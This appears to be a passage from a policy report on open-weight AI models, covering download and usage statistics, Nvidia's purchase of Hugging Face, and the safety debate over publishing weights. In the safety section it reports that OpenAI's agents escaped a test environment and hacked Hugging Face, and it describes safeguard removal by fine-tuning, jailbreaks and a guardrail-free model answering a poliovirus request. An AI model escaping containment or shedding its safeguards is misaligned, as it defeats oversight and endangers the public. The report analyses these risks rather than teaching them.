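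The leading example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is more than Lambert and Brand counted for all Chinese language models over more than two years. It is also about 70% of all the downloads Longpre and colleagues counted in five years, which shows how much their filters remove. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads. Those with more than 100 billion, including DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V4, account for 1%, so the hub's totals contain little information about the models that chip makers competed to support.

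Qwen's lead had grown. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), cites Hugging Face's count of about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion across all platforms, including ModelScope.

The two Qwen figures imply that a third of Qwen downloads happen outside Hugging Face only if both cover the same months. Fortune (2026) describes the 3 billion as the total for the past six months, while CCPIT calls it cumulative. If the 3 billion includes earlier years, some of the difference consists of older downloads from Hugging Face. Newspapers also compared Alibaba's 3 billion with much smaller figures for Google and Meta, but Alibaba's figure is the company's own count across several platforms, while the others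 cover only one hub.

Derivative counts have the same weakness. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, put the number of Qwen derivatives at over 100,000 in March. By August, according to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google. People were adding about 180 to 210 a day, or roughly 40,000 in seven months. Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000, perhaps because it includes other platforms.

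Many of these derivatives are conversions with no further training. The AI Wire reports 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54. If the total of 151,448 includes these conversions, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Lambert and Brand exclude conversions, which is one reason their 69% is better evidence of developers building on Qwen than the larger totals are. Intermediaries also remain important. Unsloth, which publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google.

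Token counts also favoured Chinese models. Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* reports that Chinese models produced 34.25 trillion of the 69 trillion tokens OpenRouter handled in the week of 3 to 9 August, just under half. This share is not directly comparable with the 72.7% reported for January, which covers only leading open models. The August total seems to include closed models such as GPT and Claude, which makes a share of nearly half a stronger result.

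None of these records shows who downloaded the models or why. Surveys, research papers and estimates of use by country provide some of that information.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million. Nvidia must therefore value Hugging Face mostly for its future or its place in the industry. According to KSL's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $13B*, about $11.9 billion will go to investors, and Nvidia will set aside up to $1 billion in shares for employees who stay.

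No chip maker had controlled the hub until then. AMD and Amazon, which both make rival AI chips, had invested in it in 2023, along with Salesforce and others. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Clément Delangue, one of the hub's founders, had once turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA and had warned about the concentration of power in AI. NVIDIA wrote in its announcement that Delangue had approached the company about a sale.

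The announcement promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's processors. An outright ban on rivals seems unlikely, because developers would notice it at once. But a hub's owner can help or hinder companies less visibly, for instance through storage limits and download speeds. In August, the Allen Institute for AI, which made Olmo 3, announced an agreement under which Hugging Face roughly tripled its storage to nearly two petabytes and exempted it from the usual limits on traffic, which lets users download its largest datasets at full speed (Ai2, 2026). This agreement helps a non-profit that publishes everything it makes, but a chip maker that owned a hub could offer similar terms to companies that use its chips.

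The owner also decides which launch instructions appear beside a model and which hardware its engineers support first. Hugging Face's Transformers library matters here because many developers use it to try new models. SiliconANGLE reports that some analysts and developers expect other companies' hardware to be slowly neglected until Nvidia's chips are the only practical choice. V4-Flash's problems on older AMD chips show how much a lack of maintenance can matter, even when nobody intends harm.

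Nvidia responds that model weights are just numbers, and that open-source engines such as vLLM and SGLang already run them on every available accelerator. Delangue added that anyone who dislikes the company's decisions can copy its code and develop a separate version. SiliconANGLE considers this threat a stronger safeguard than any promise, because Nvidia has paid for developers' trust and would lose that trust if it tilted the platform in its own favor.

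The argument works better for the software than for the hub. A competitor can copy Transformers in minutes, but copying 3 million models would take a great deal of storage, and the competitor would also have to persuade 18 million users to move. Another large hub, ModelScope, already exists, and permissive licences allow people to upload most popular models elsewhere. Developers could therefore leave if Nvidia treated them badly enough, but they might not leave over small disadvantages for AMD's or Huawei's chips.

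Nvidia would also gain Hugging Face's records, including the unpublished download data that Longpre and colleagues and Lambert and Brand both relied on. Nvidia, which has published more than 500 models of its own, could see which models are gaining users before its competitors do. KSL notes that such data could help it catch up with leading AI laboratories. Researchers who want to study the market would have to ask Nvidia, the market's largest chip supplier, for the data.

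The US Justice Department has begun to ask about these risks. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, cites two unnamed people who say officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, how Nvidia could use the hub to harm rivals, and who Hugging Face's competitors are. Such questions are routine in merger reviews and do not imply that the department will try to block the sale. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

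## What surveys, publications and country estimates say about users

Open-weight models have a much larger share in scientific research than in company budgets. In the first half of 2026, 44% of scientific papers that used a single family of language models used an open-weight one. Surveys of businesses in 2025 put open models' share at 11–13%. The best-known estimates by country cover DeepSeek's own app and website, so they are weak evidence of how widely its weights have spread.

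### Models in scientific papers

In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21.3 million full-text papers for the names of language models. A match doesn't prove that the researchers used the model, since many papers mention GPT only as background. A match may not even refer to a model. "Solar", for example, usually refers to energy rather than the model SOLAR.

Dunivin therefore trained one classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to recognize ambiguous names and a second to tell use from mention. A third removed statements in which authors disclose that ChatGPT helped them write the paper. Dunivin checked labels from DeepSeek's V4-Flash against 150 passages labelled by hand, then used V4-Flash to label the training examples for the first two classifiers. The second classifier agreed with V4-Flash 89% of the time. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to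 June 2026.

About 60% of these papers used more than one model family, often to compare them. Dunivin counted these papers separately from those that used only one family, because only teams using a single family had to choose it over the others. A team that tests Qwen alongside GPT, Llama and Gemini may conclude that Qwen is the worst of the four. The table gives the share of papers in each group that used each family in the first half of 2026.

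| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

Papers in the last column used 3.5 model families on average, so the column's percentages add up to far more than 100. Across both groups combined, about 48% of papers used Qwen and about 57% used GPT. The gap was much wider among papers that used only one family, where GPT's share was twice Qwen's, though it had fallen from 80.9% in 2023. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in these single-family papers, or about 27% of all single-family papers.

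Dunivin argues that this growth is not a turn towards open science. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates a 37.1% chance that a 2026 paper from a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% for a paper with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the figures were 15.0% and 18.5% respectively. If researchers in China simply valued openness more, they should have used those models more often too.

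That is a good argument about the difference between the two groups, but it doesn't show that openness was unimportant to either. A researcher who needs the weights for fine-tuning may pick the best ones available. Chinese models also spread well beyond China, as shown by the rise from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2%.

The comparison between countries is less certain than the totals. Even after a search of author profiles, Dunivin could identify an institution's country for just 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen. The study also classifies model families rather than individual models, so a paper that used one of Alibaba's closed Qwen models would probably count as open-weight. The figures do not separate researchers who ran the weights themselves from those who paid a cloud service to run them.

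### Surveys of businesses

Investors in closed developers sponsored the main surveys of companies. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) surveyed technical leaders for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo Ventures (2025) followed with a larger report in December. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed executives for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, tracks what its customers pay for. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports Ramp's results.

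| Source | Sample | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, mid-2025 | Over 150 technical leaders at start-ups and larger companies | Open models' share of AI workloads | 13%, down from 19% in late 2024 |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | 495 buyers | Open models' share of the market | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Preference for closed models | Over a third prefer them |
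| Ramp, July 2026 | Ramp customers that pay for AI | Share paying platforms that serve open and Chinese models | 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January |

The 13% comes from heise online's *Changing of the guard* and the 11% from Aigazine's *Enterprise AI market hits $37B as Meta's Llama slips*. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) gives the size of Menlo's later sample.

These percentages measure different things. A "workload" has no fixed size, so a chatbot that answers millions of customers might count the same as a program that summarizes one report a month. The preference question is even harder to interpret, because just over a third of executives prefer closed models, but the rest may either prefer open ones or have no strong view. Wang and colleagues also warn that they did not choose participants at random and that companies more advanced in AI may be overrepresented.

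Ramp's figure is more reliable than opinions because it is based on payments, but it counts companies regardless of how much they spend. A company that pays OpenAI a million dollars and an open-model host ten dollars would count towards the 6.1%. The figure leaves out companies that run open models only on their own servers. Its rise of about a third in six months suggests growing interest, and it is more recent than the Menlo surveys, which predate DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.

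### Prices and unrealized savings

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied paid use through OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models processed about 20% of the tokens but earned 4% of the revenue. They scored about 90% as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science, at a much lower price.

The paper gives the discount on open models as both 84% and 87%. At 84%, closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, which matches the ratio in the abstract. The 87% comes from average prices per million tokens of $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones, a factor of eight. Open models' shares of tokens and revenue imply a discount of about 83%, so a factor of six fits the rest of the data better. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* repeats the 87% alongside the sixfold ratio,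 although the two don't match.

To estimate possible savings, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower than an available open one. Qwen's 235-billion-weight model, for example, scored 75% on the science test at $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% at $2.00. By their middle estimate, moving all such use to better open models would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 70.6%. They applied this percentage to a worldwide market of $35.1 billion and estimated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

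That total depends heavily on the size of the market, because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of it. Nagle and Yue projected a market of $35.1 billion from Menlo's mid-2025 survey by assuming exponential growth. Menlo later estimated that companies spent $37 billion on all generative AI that year, including $19 billion on finished applications. That leaves $18 billion for models and all other infrastructure. Saving 70.6% of that would be $12.7 billion, about half the published estimate. But Dubach describes Menlo's total as US demand, so worldwide savings could be higher.

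The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching and treats test scores as a full measure of quality. Nagle, who is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, told Eastwood that switching is costly in the short run. He and Yue acknowledge that buyers may have good reasons to pay more. Their result is better evidence of how much buyers value things other than price and test scores than of how much companies could save.

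OpenRouter's users have since moved towards open models. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz puts open models' share at 69.1% of tokens in a later snapshot that leaves out unnamed models. Much of the growth came from cheap models such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Spending has shifted less. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had only about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, so its customers paid about seven times as much per token as everyone else.

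### Why downloads and spending differ

Low prices explain part of the gap between open models' lead in downloads and their small share of spending. If open and closed models processed the same number of tokens and closed ones cost six times as much, open models would account for only a seventh of the revenue. Many downloads also involve small models or automated tests that nobody would have paid for.

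Some use of AI models never appears as spending on them. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers pays for chips, electricity and engineers, but gets no bill for the model. If it rents servers instead, the bill may list only computing time. Payment records can't capture this use, but surveys could by asking companies what software they run on the servers.

Running a model privately can also be expensive, even when its licence is free. Chips cost money even when idle, so a machine that is busy a tenth of the time costs about ten times as much per answer as one that is always busy. The executives Wang and colleagues surveyed said the total costs of open and closed models were converging, and gave a shortage of AI staff as a reason to prefer closed models.

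Support and legal responsibility may also matter. Nagle and Yue suggest that an established supplier gives customers someone to hold liable, which a small host may not. Some companies are wary of Chinese models, or wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. Wang and colleagues were surprised that executives cited data security as a reason to use closed models, since a company can run an open model itself without sending its data to anyone. Those executives may have been comparing a trusted supplier with an unfamiliar host.

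Companies also tend to stay with the supplier they have. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Either high switching costs or customer satisfaction could explain this. Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations for the low use of open models and say they cannot separate them with their data.

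### DeepSeek's users by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Republic World (2026) adds figures for Iran and several African countries. A large share of a small market may mean few users, so the table combines these figures with earlier Microsoft estimates of how many people use AI at all.

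| Country | DeepSeek's market share, late 2025 | Working-age people who use AI, to mid-2025 | Implied DeepSeek users |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | 15.4% | 13.7% |
| Belarus | 56% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| Cuba | 49% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Russia | 43% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Iran | 25% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Ethiopia and Uganda | 11–14% | 6.4% | 0.7–0.9% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats market share as a share of AI users. It suggests that fewer than one in a hundred working-age people in Ethiopia and Uganda used DeepSeek. But Microsoft describes DeepSeek's popularity in Africa as "surging" and estimates use there at two to four times the level in other regions.

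*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft estimates overall AI use, but not how it calculates DeepSeek's share. Microsoft starts with the proportion of Windows users who visit AI services such as ChatGPT, Copilot or DeepSeek, and multiplies it by an estimate of how many people have a computer or tablet. It then adds people on phones by assuming that AI use follows each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. If 5% of people use AI on a computer and the ratio is two, the method adds 10% for phones and subtracts 0.5% for overlap, which gives 14.5%, most of it based on that assumption.

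The method works worst in some of the places where DeepSeek seems strongest. Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China. They also pool small samples, so Ethiopia and Uganda share one estimate with six other East African countries. Dividing that regional figure by the number of people online in Burundi implausibly implies that 55% of Burundi's internet users use AI, more than in Norway.

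Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek's app, although it hosts DeepSeek's models too, and it has barred its employees from using DeepSeek, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft's report describes a race between the United States and China to promote their models abroad, and evidence of Chinese gains could help American companies win government support for their exports. Outsiders can't check the figures because the data are private.

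A more basic problem is that people could use DeepSeek's app even if its weights were closed. Microsoft credits both the MIT licence and the free chatbot for DeepSeek's growth, but a company could offer a closed model for free too. American services face restrictions in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek was often popular where it was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. The method would also miss an African company that runs DeepSeek's weights inside its own product.

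### Poorer countries and smaller organizations

Open weights could help poorer countries by letting local companies offer AI without paying a foreign developer. Nagle expects these countries to turn to open models for this reason. That is plausible, but the country estimates don't test it, and Dunivin's study compares papers by their links to China rather than by national income.

Overall AI use has grown faster in richer countries. Microsoft estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South used AI in late 2025. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* gives later figures of 27.5% and 15.4%, so the gap grew from 10.6 to 12.1 percentage points. The gap might have grown more without DeepSeek, but cheap models haven't closed it.

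Internet access seems to be a larger obstacle than the price of models. Misra and colleagues had enough data to make separate estimates for 15 countries where few people are online. Only 9% of working-age people there used AI, but 23% of those with internet access did, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. An open licence doesn't help people who are offline, and a local host still has to buy chips and electricity.

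The clearest sign that a new model can bring in new users comes from China, where the share of working-age people using AI rose from 8% to 20% in the months after R1's release. The American share stayed near 25% over the same months. The 15.4% in the table is an average over a longer period. Misra and colleagues attribute the increase to DeepSeek's users. These data also measure use of a free service rather than downloads of weights.

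There is even less evidence about smaller organizations. Wang and colleagues write that start-ups often use fine-tuned open models while large companies have moved away from fine-tuning, but their survey covered only large companies. Menlo's mid-2025 survey included start-ups, but its 13% figure combines them with larger firms. The belief that open models particularly help small businesses, schools and clinics therefore rests mainly on the models' low price and the freedom to adapt them, not on counts of how many such organizations use them.

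## The safety arguments for and against publishing weights

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines are hard to count and supervise. Critics fear that some of them will use capable models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Supporters expect wide access to make AI safer, because more people can study the models and use them for defence. The two sides accept many of the same facts but disagree most about how much a release adds to what attackers can already do.

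The dispute reached national politics in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organizations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, opposed restrictions in the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stated his own position on Anthropic's website on 27 July.

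### The case against release

Critics argue from four premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them.
2. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with the model.
4. Some capabilities could help a small group cause mass harm.

They conclude that developers should not publish models with those capabilities.

Publication is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a hub can stop distributing a model, but existing copies keep working. Meta tried to limit who could use its first Llama model in 2023, but the weights spread anyway. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish a closed model later but can never close an open one. That favours waiting when nobody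 yet knows how dangerous a model is. The letter's signatories reply that attackers can breach closed systems too, and a developer can't recall stolen weights either. But theft may never happen, whereas any attacker can download published weights.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes thousands of models on Hugging Face from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Users can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards too, with carefully worded requests known as jailbreaks, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers may be able to train the safeguards away if the developer offers fine-tuning. But the developer of a closed model can change its filters or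 cancel the account if it notices, and the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. The most promising answer for open models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards exposes less dangerous knowledge. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes encouraging early results with this method.

Some hosts could monitor how open-weight models are used. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish private computers and rented servers, where the developer sees nothing, from services that specialize in hosting models. Those services know which models they run and could watch for misuse. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect their misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Quantization and distillation weaken that protection over time by reducing the hardware needed. Monitoring has limits for closed models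 too, because security researchers and criminals both look for software flaws, and a developer can't easily tell them apart.

A biological attack is the main example of mass harm. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while defending against one takes years even in the best case. Sceptics respond that attackers are not held back by a lack of information. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve on internet access for planning a biological attack, and they suggest that it may be better to intervene at later stages of an attack.

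Those studies tested much weaker models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These results suggest that missing knowledge is a smaller obstacle than it was, though written answers don't show that a novice could do the laboratory work. A demonstration reported by Tech Policy Press is weaker evidence. A researcher at CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus, and it answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such a request, but not that its answer was correct or hard to find elsewhere.

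The critics' conclusion applies to only some open-weight models and excludes the small ones that make up most downloads from Hugging Face. It also depends on an assumption that critics often leave unstated, that withholding a model would keep the capability from attackers.

### The case for release

Supporters also have four premises:

1. Outsiders can inspect a published model and improve it.
2. Defenders get the model as well as attackers.
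3. Release spreads power over AI among more people.
4. Similar tools already exist.

They conclude that release adds little risk and brings large benefits.

Outside researchers clearly benefit from having the weights. Some research on how models work internally is impossible without them, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents others from repeating experiments on them. The letter's signatories go further and compare open weights with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security.

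The comparison with open-source software is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, while a model's weights contain no readable instructions. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, but Tse and colleagues note that a corrected open model helps only the people who install it. Amodei rejects the claim that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but the signatories wrote only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

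A recent attack supports the claim that open weights help defenders. Philip Rathle, a technology executive interviewed in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, says that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face. He says Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also treats the incident as evidence against relying on closed models alone.

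One incident can't show whether release helps defenders more than attackers, and the balance probably differs by field. A software company can run a new model on its own code before attackers find the flaws, then send customers a fix. Many customers install fixes late, but a fix can exist within days, whereas defence against a new biological virus has no equivalent. A closed developer could also give trusted defenders early access, but it would have to decide who counts as a defender and might leave out small organizations.

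Publishing weights spreads some kinds of power more than others. A company with its own copy of a model can decide what the model may say, and can keep using it if the developer raises prices or shuts down. Kapoor and colleagues expect more competition among companies that build on the models, but little change in the concentrated markets for chips and computing. Open models can also create dependence. Most of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted start from Qwen models, so a hidden flaw in a Qwen model could reach many products.

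The case for publishing weights depends mostly on the claim that similar tools already exist. If they don't, supporters must show that better research and more competition outweigh a serious danger rather than a small one.

### How to estimate what a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk with a release minus the risk without it. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
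2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against these steps. Those six might still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it.

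Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. The first was automated searching for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools on their own systems, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Hugging Face's difficulty in getting a frontier model during an attack shows that this assumption can fail.

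Their other case was fake sexual images of real people. Before open image generators existed, one automated account on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images of women with older techniques. But people with little skill could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person and run them on ordinary laptops. Platforms could remove the images and the specialized models, but nobody could withdraw the general models. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk.

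The same method can support publishing a weak model and withholding a strong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups a year attack hospital networks. A group succeeds 2% of the time with the best existing open-weight model and 10% of the time with the best closed one. The closed model's safeguards stop 90 groups from using it, so those 90 use the open model. The expected number of successful attacks is 90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.10 = 2.8 a year. The table shows what happens when a developer publishes a new model.

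| New open-weight model | Success rate with it | Successful attacks a year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.80 | – |
| Well behind the closed frontier, just ahead of other open models | 2.2% | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Halfway between the open and closed leaders | 6% | 6.40 | 3.60 |
| Level with the closed frontier | 10% | 10.00 | 7.20 |

A developer could reasonably publish the model at 2.2% if it brought substantial benefits, because almost every attacker already had something nearly as good. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the model at 10%, even though an equally capable closed model exists, because publishing the weights would give that capability to the 90 groups that the closed model's safeguards had kept out.

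The halfway model is clearly weaker than the best closed model, but it still adds 3.6 attacks a year because most attackers can't use the closed model. The argument that similar tools already exist is good only if the attackers in question can get those tools, which is often overlooked. The quality of closed models' safeguards therefore matters. If they stopped only half the groups, there would already be 6 successful attacks a year, and the frontier-level release would add 4 instead of 7.2.

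A delay before open models match closed ones can also lower attackers' success rates, but only if defenders use the time. If hospitals use the best closed model to find and repair flaws for several months before an open model matches it, the open model will be less useful to attackers when it arrives.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on the biology test. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, performed about as well as gpt-oss-120b. Comparing it only with the closed model therefore overstates both what the release added and the case for withholding it. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some biological capability.

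Marginal risk alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of. That last gap is more serious because a release can't be reversed, and people may discover new uses for a model long after its developer has finished testing it.

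### When small additions add up

Each release in a long series can look harmless. In the hospital example, forty releases that each raised the success rate by 0.2 percentage points would take it from 2% to 10%. Each would add 0.18 attacks a year, but together they would add 7.2, as many as the single release that looked unacceptable. A developer could also split one large step into several small ones by publishing intermediate versions.

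If developers compare each model with the latest one already available, the baseline moves and every release makes the next look safer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring the risk each model adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently state whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models now available, a choice that can determine the result.

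Some companies' safety policies use the moving baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen organizations with published frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it should be held to lower safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

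The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, though it also recognizes that a moving baseline allows "risk creep". Even then, if hospitals repair their systems as fast as models improve, the number of attacks might be the same after forty releases as it was before them.

This objection rules out measuring marginal risk only from the previous release, but an analyst can still measure it from other baselines. A developer could report the change in risk both since the last release and since a fixed date, and withhold a model if either is too large.

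### Whether restraint is futile

Developers sometimes defend releasing a model by saying that a rival would publish a similar one anyway. If the rival will soon do so, and having two such models public is hardly riskier than having one, then withholding the model gives up its benefits without making anyone safer.

Withholding weights can be worthwhile even when it only delays the outcome, depending on how soon a rival would publish an equal model. In the hospital example, the first developer's release would add no attacks if the rival published on the same day. If the rival needed six months, the release would add about 3.6 attacks, half of the yearly figure, and hospitals would have six months less to prepare.

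A second model may also add more risk than the argument assumes. Williams and colleagues point out that accidents, such as harmful health advice, tend to increase with the number of users. People can also combine two models with different strengths to do things neither could do alone.

The rival's decision may also depend on the first developer's. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) describes the policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026. The policy places a model in a lower tier if it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the relevant field. Models that match or exceed that level need an ethics committee's approval before DeepSeek can publish the weights. DeepSeek's next model may therefore need less scrutiny if another company releases a stronger one first. OpenAI's clause about rivals works in a similar way. When several developers follow such rules, each release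 makes the next easier to justify, so a developer that publishes because it expects others to do so makes it more likely that they will.

The futility argument is more convincing for ordinary capabilities, which many companies can produce, than for frontier ones, where only a few companies could publish an equivalent model and they might keep an agreement not to.

Amodei argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a strong objection to the ban, but his own proposal to test models before release has the same weakness if only one country adopts it. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global, and writes that China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

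### What the main parties want

The July letter is mainly about American competitiveness. Its signatories want the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't name any capability that would justify keeping a model closed.

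They do ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but it is unclear whether a dangerous result in a pre-release test would count. If only harm outside testing counts, the protections would come after the weights had been released, which nobody can reverse.

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Microsoft's later copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) adds Google, Amazon, chip makers such as AMD and Intel, and many companies that host open models or build on them. Signing doesn't commit companies that sell closed models to publishing their best ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips run both open and closed models, shared the letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune (2026).

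Although Anthropic did not sign, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in his statement and writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this, since such a government could train a model in secret. Open weights do matter to his second fear, the misuse of powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

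He supports three measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, action against large-scale distillation of American models, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Only the tests deal directly with published weights. Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells its own models to American government and defence customers, so its concern must be about which state has the capability. Mishcon accepts that this may be sound American policy but does not regard it as a safety argument.

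The proposed tests could affect open models more than their even-handed wording suggests. To test an open model fairly, evaluators have to assume that attackers will remove its safeguards, while a closed model can pass with them in place. For highly capable models, the same test could let a closed model through and block an open one of equal ability. That might be the right result, but it would also benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants testing to determine whether open models are riskier, but Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, seems to have already decided that they are. Cybernews quotes him as saying that they carry "more risk by definition".

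The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restrictions a greater danger than open models. It argues that open and closed models suit different purposes, and that limiting open ones would reduce competition and give the government more influence over access to information. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing open models would favour closed ones in the United States and let other countries lead in open ones.

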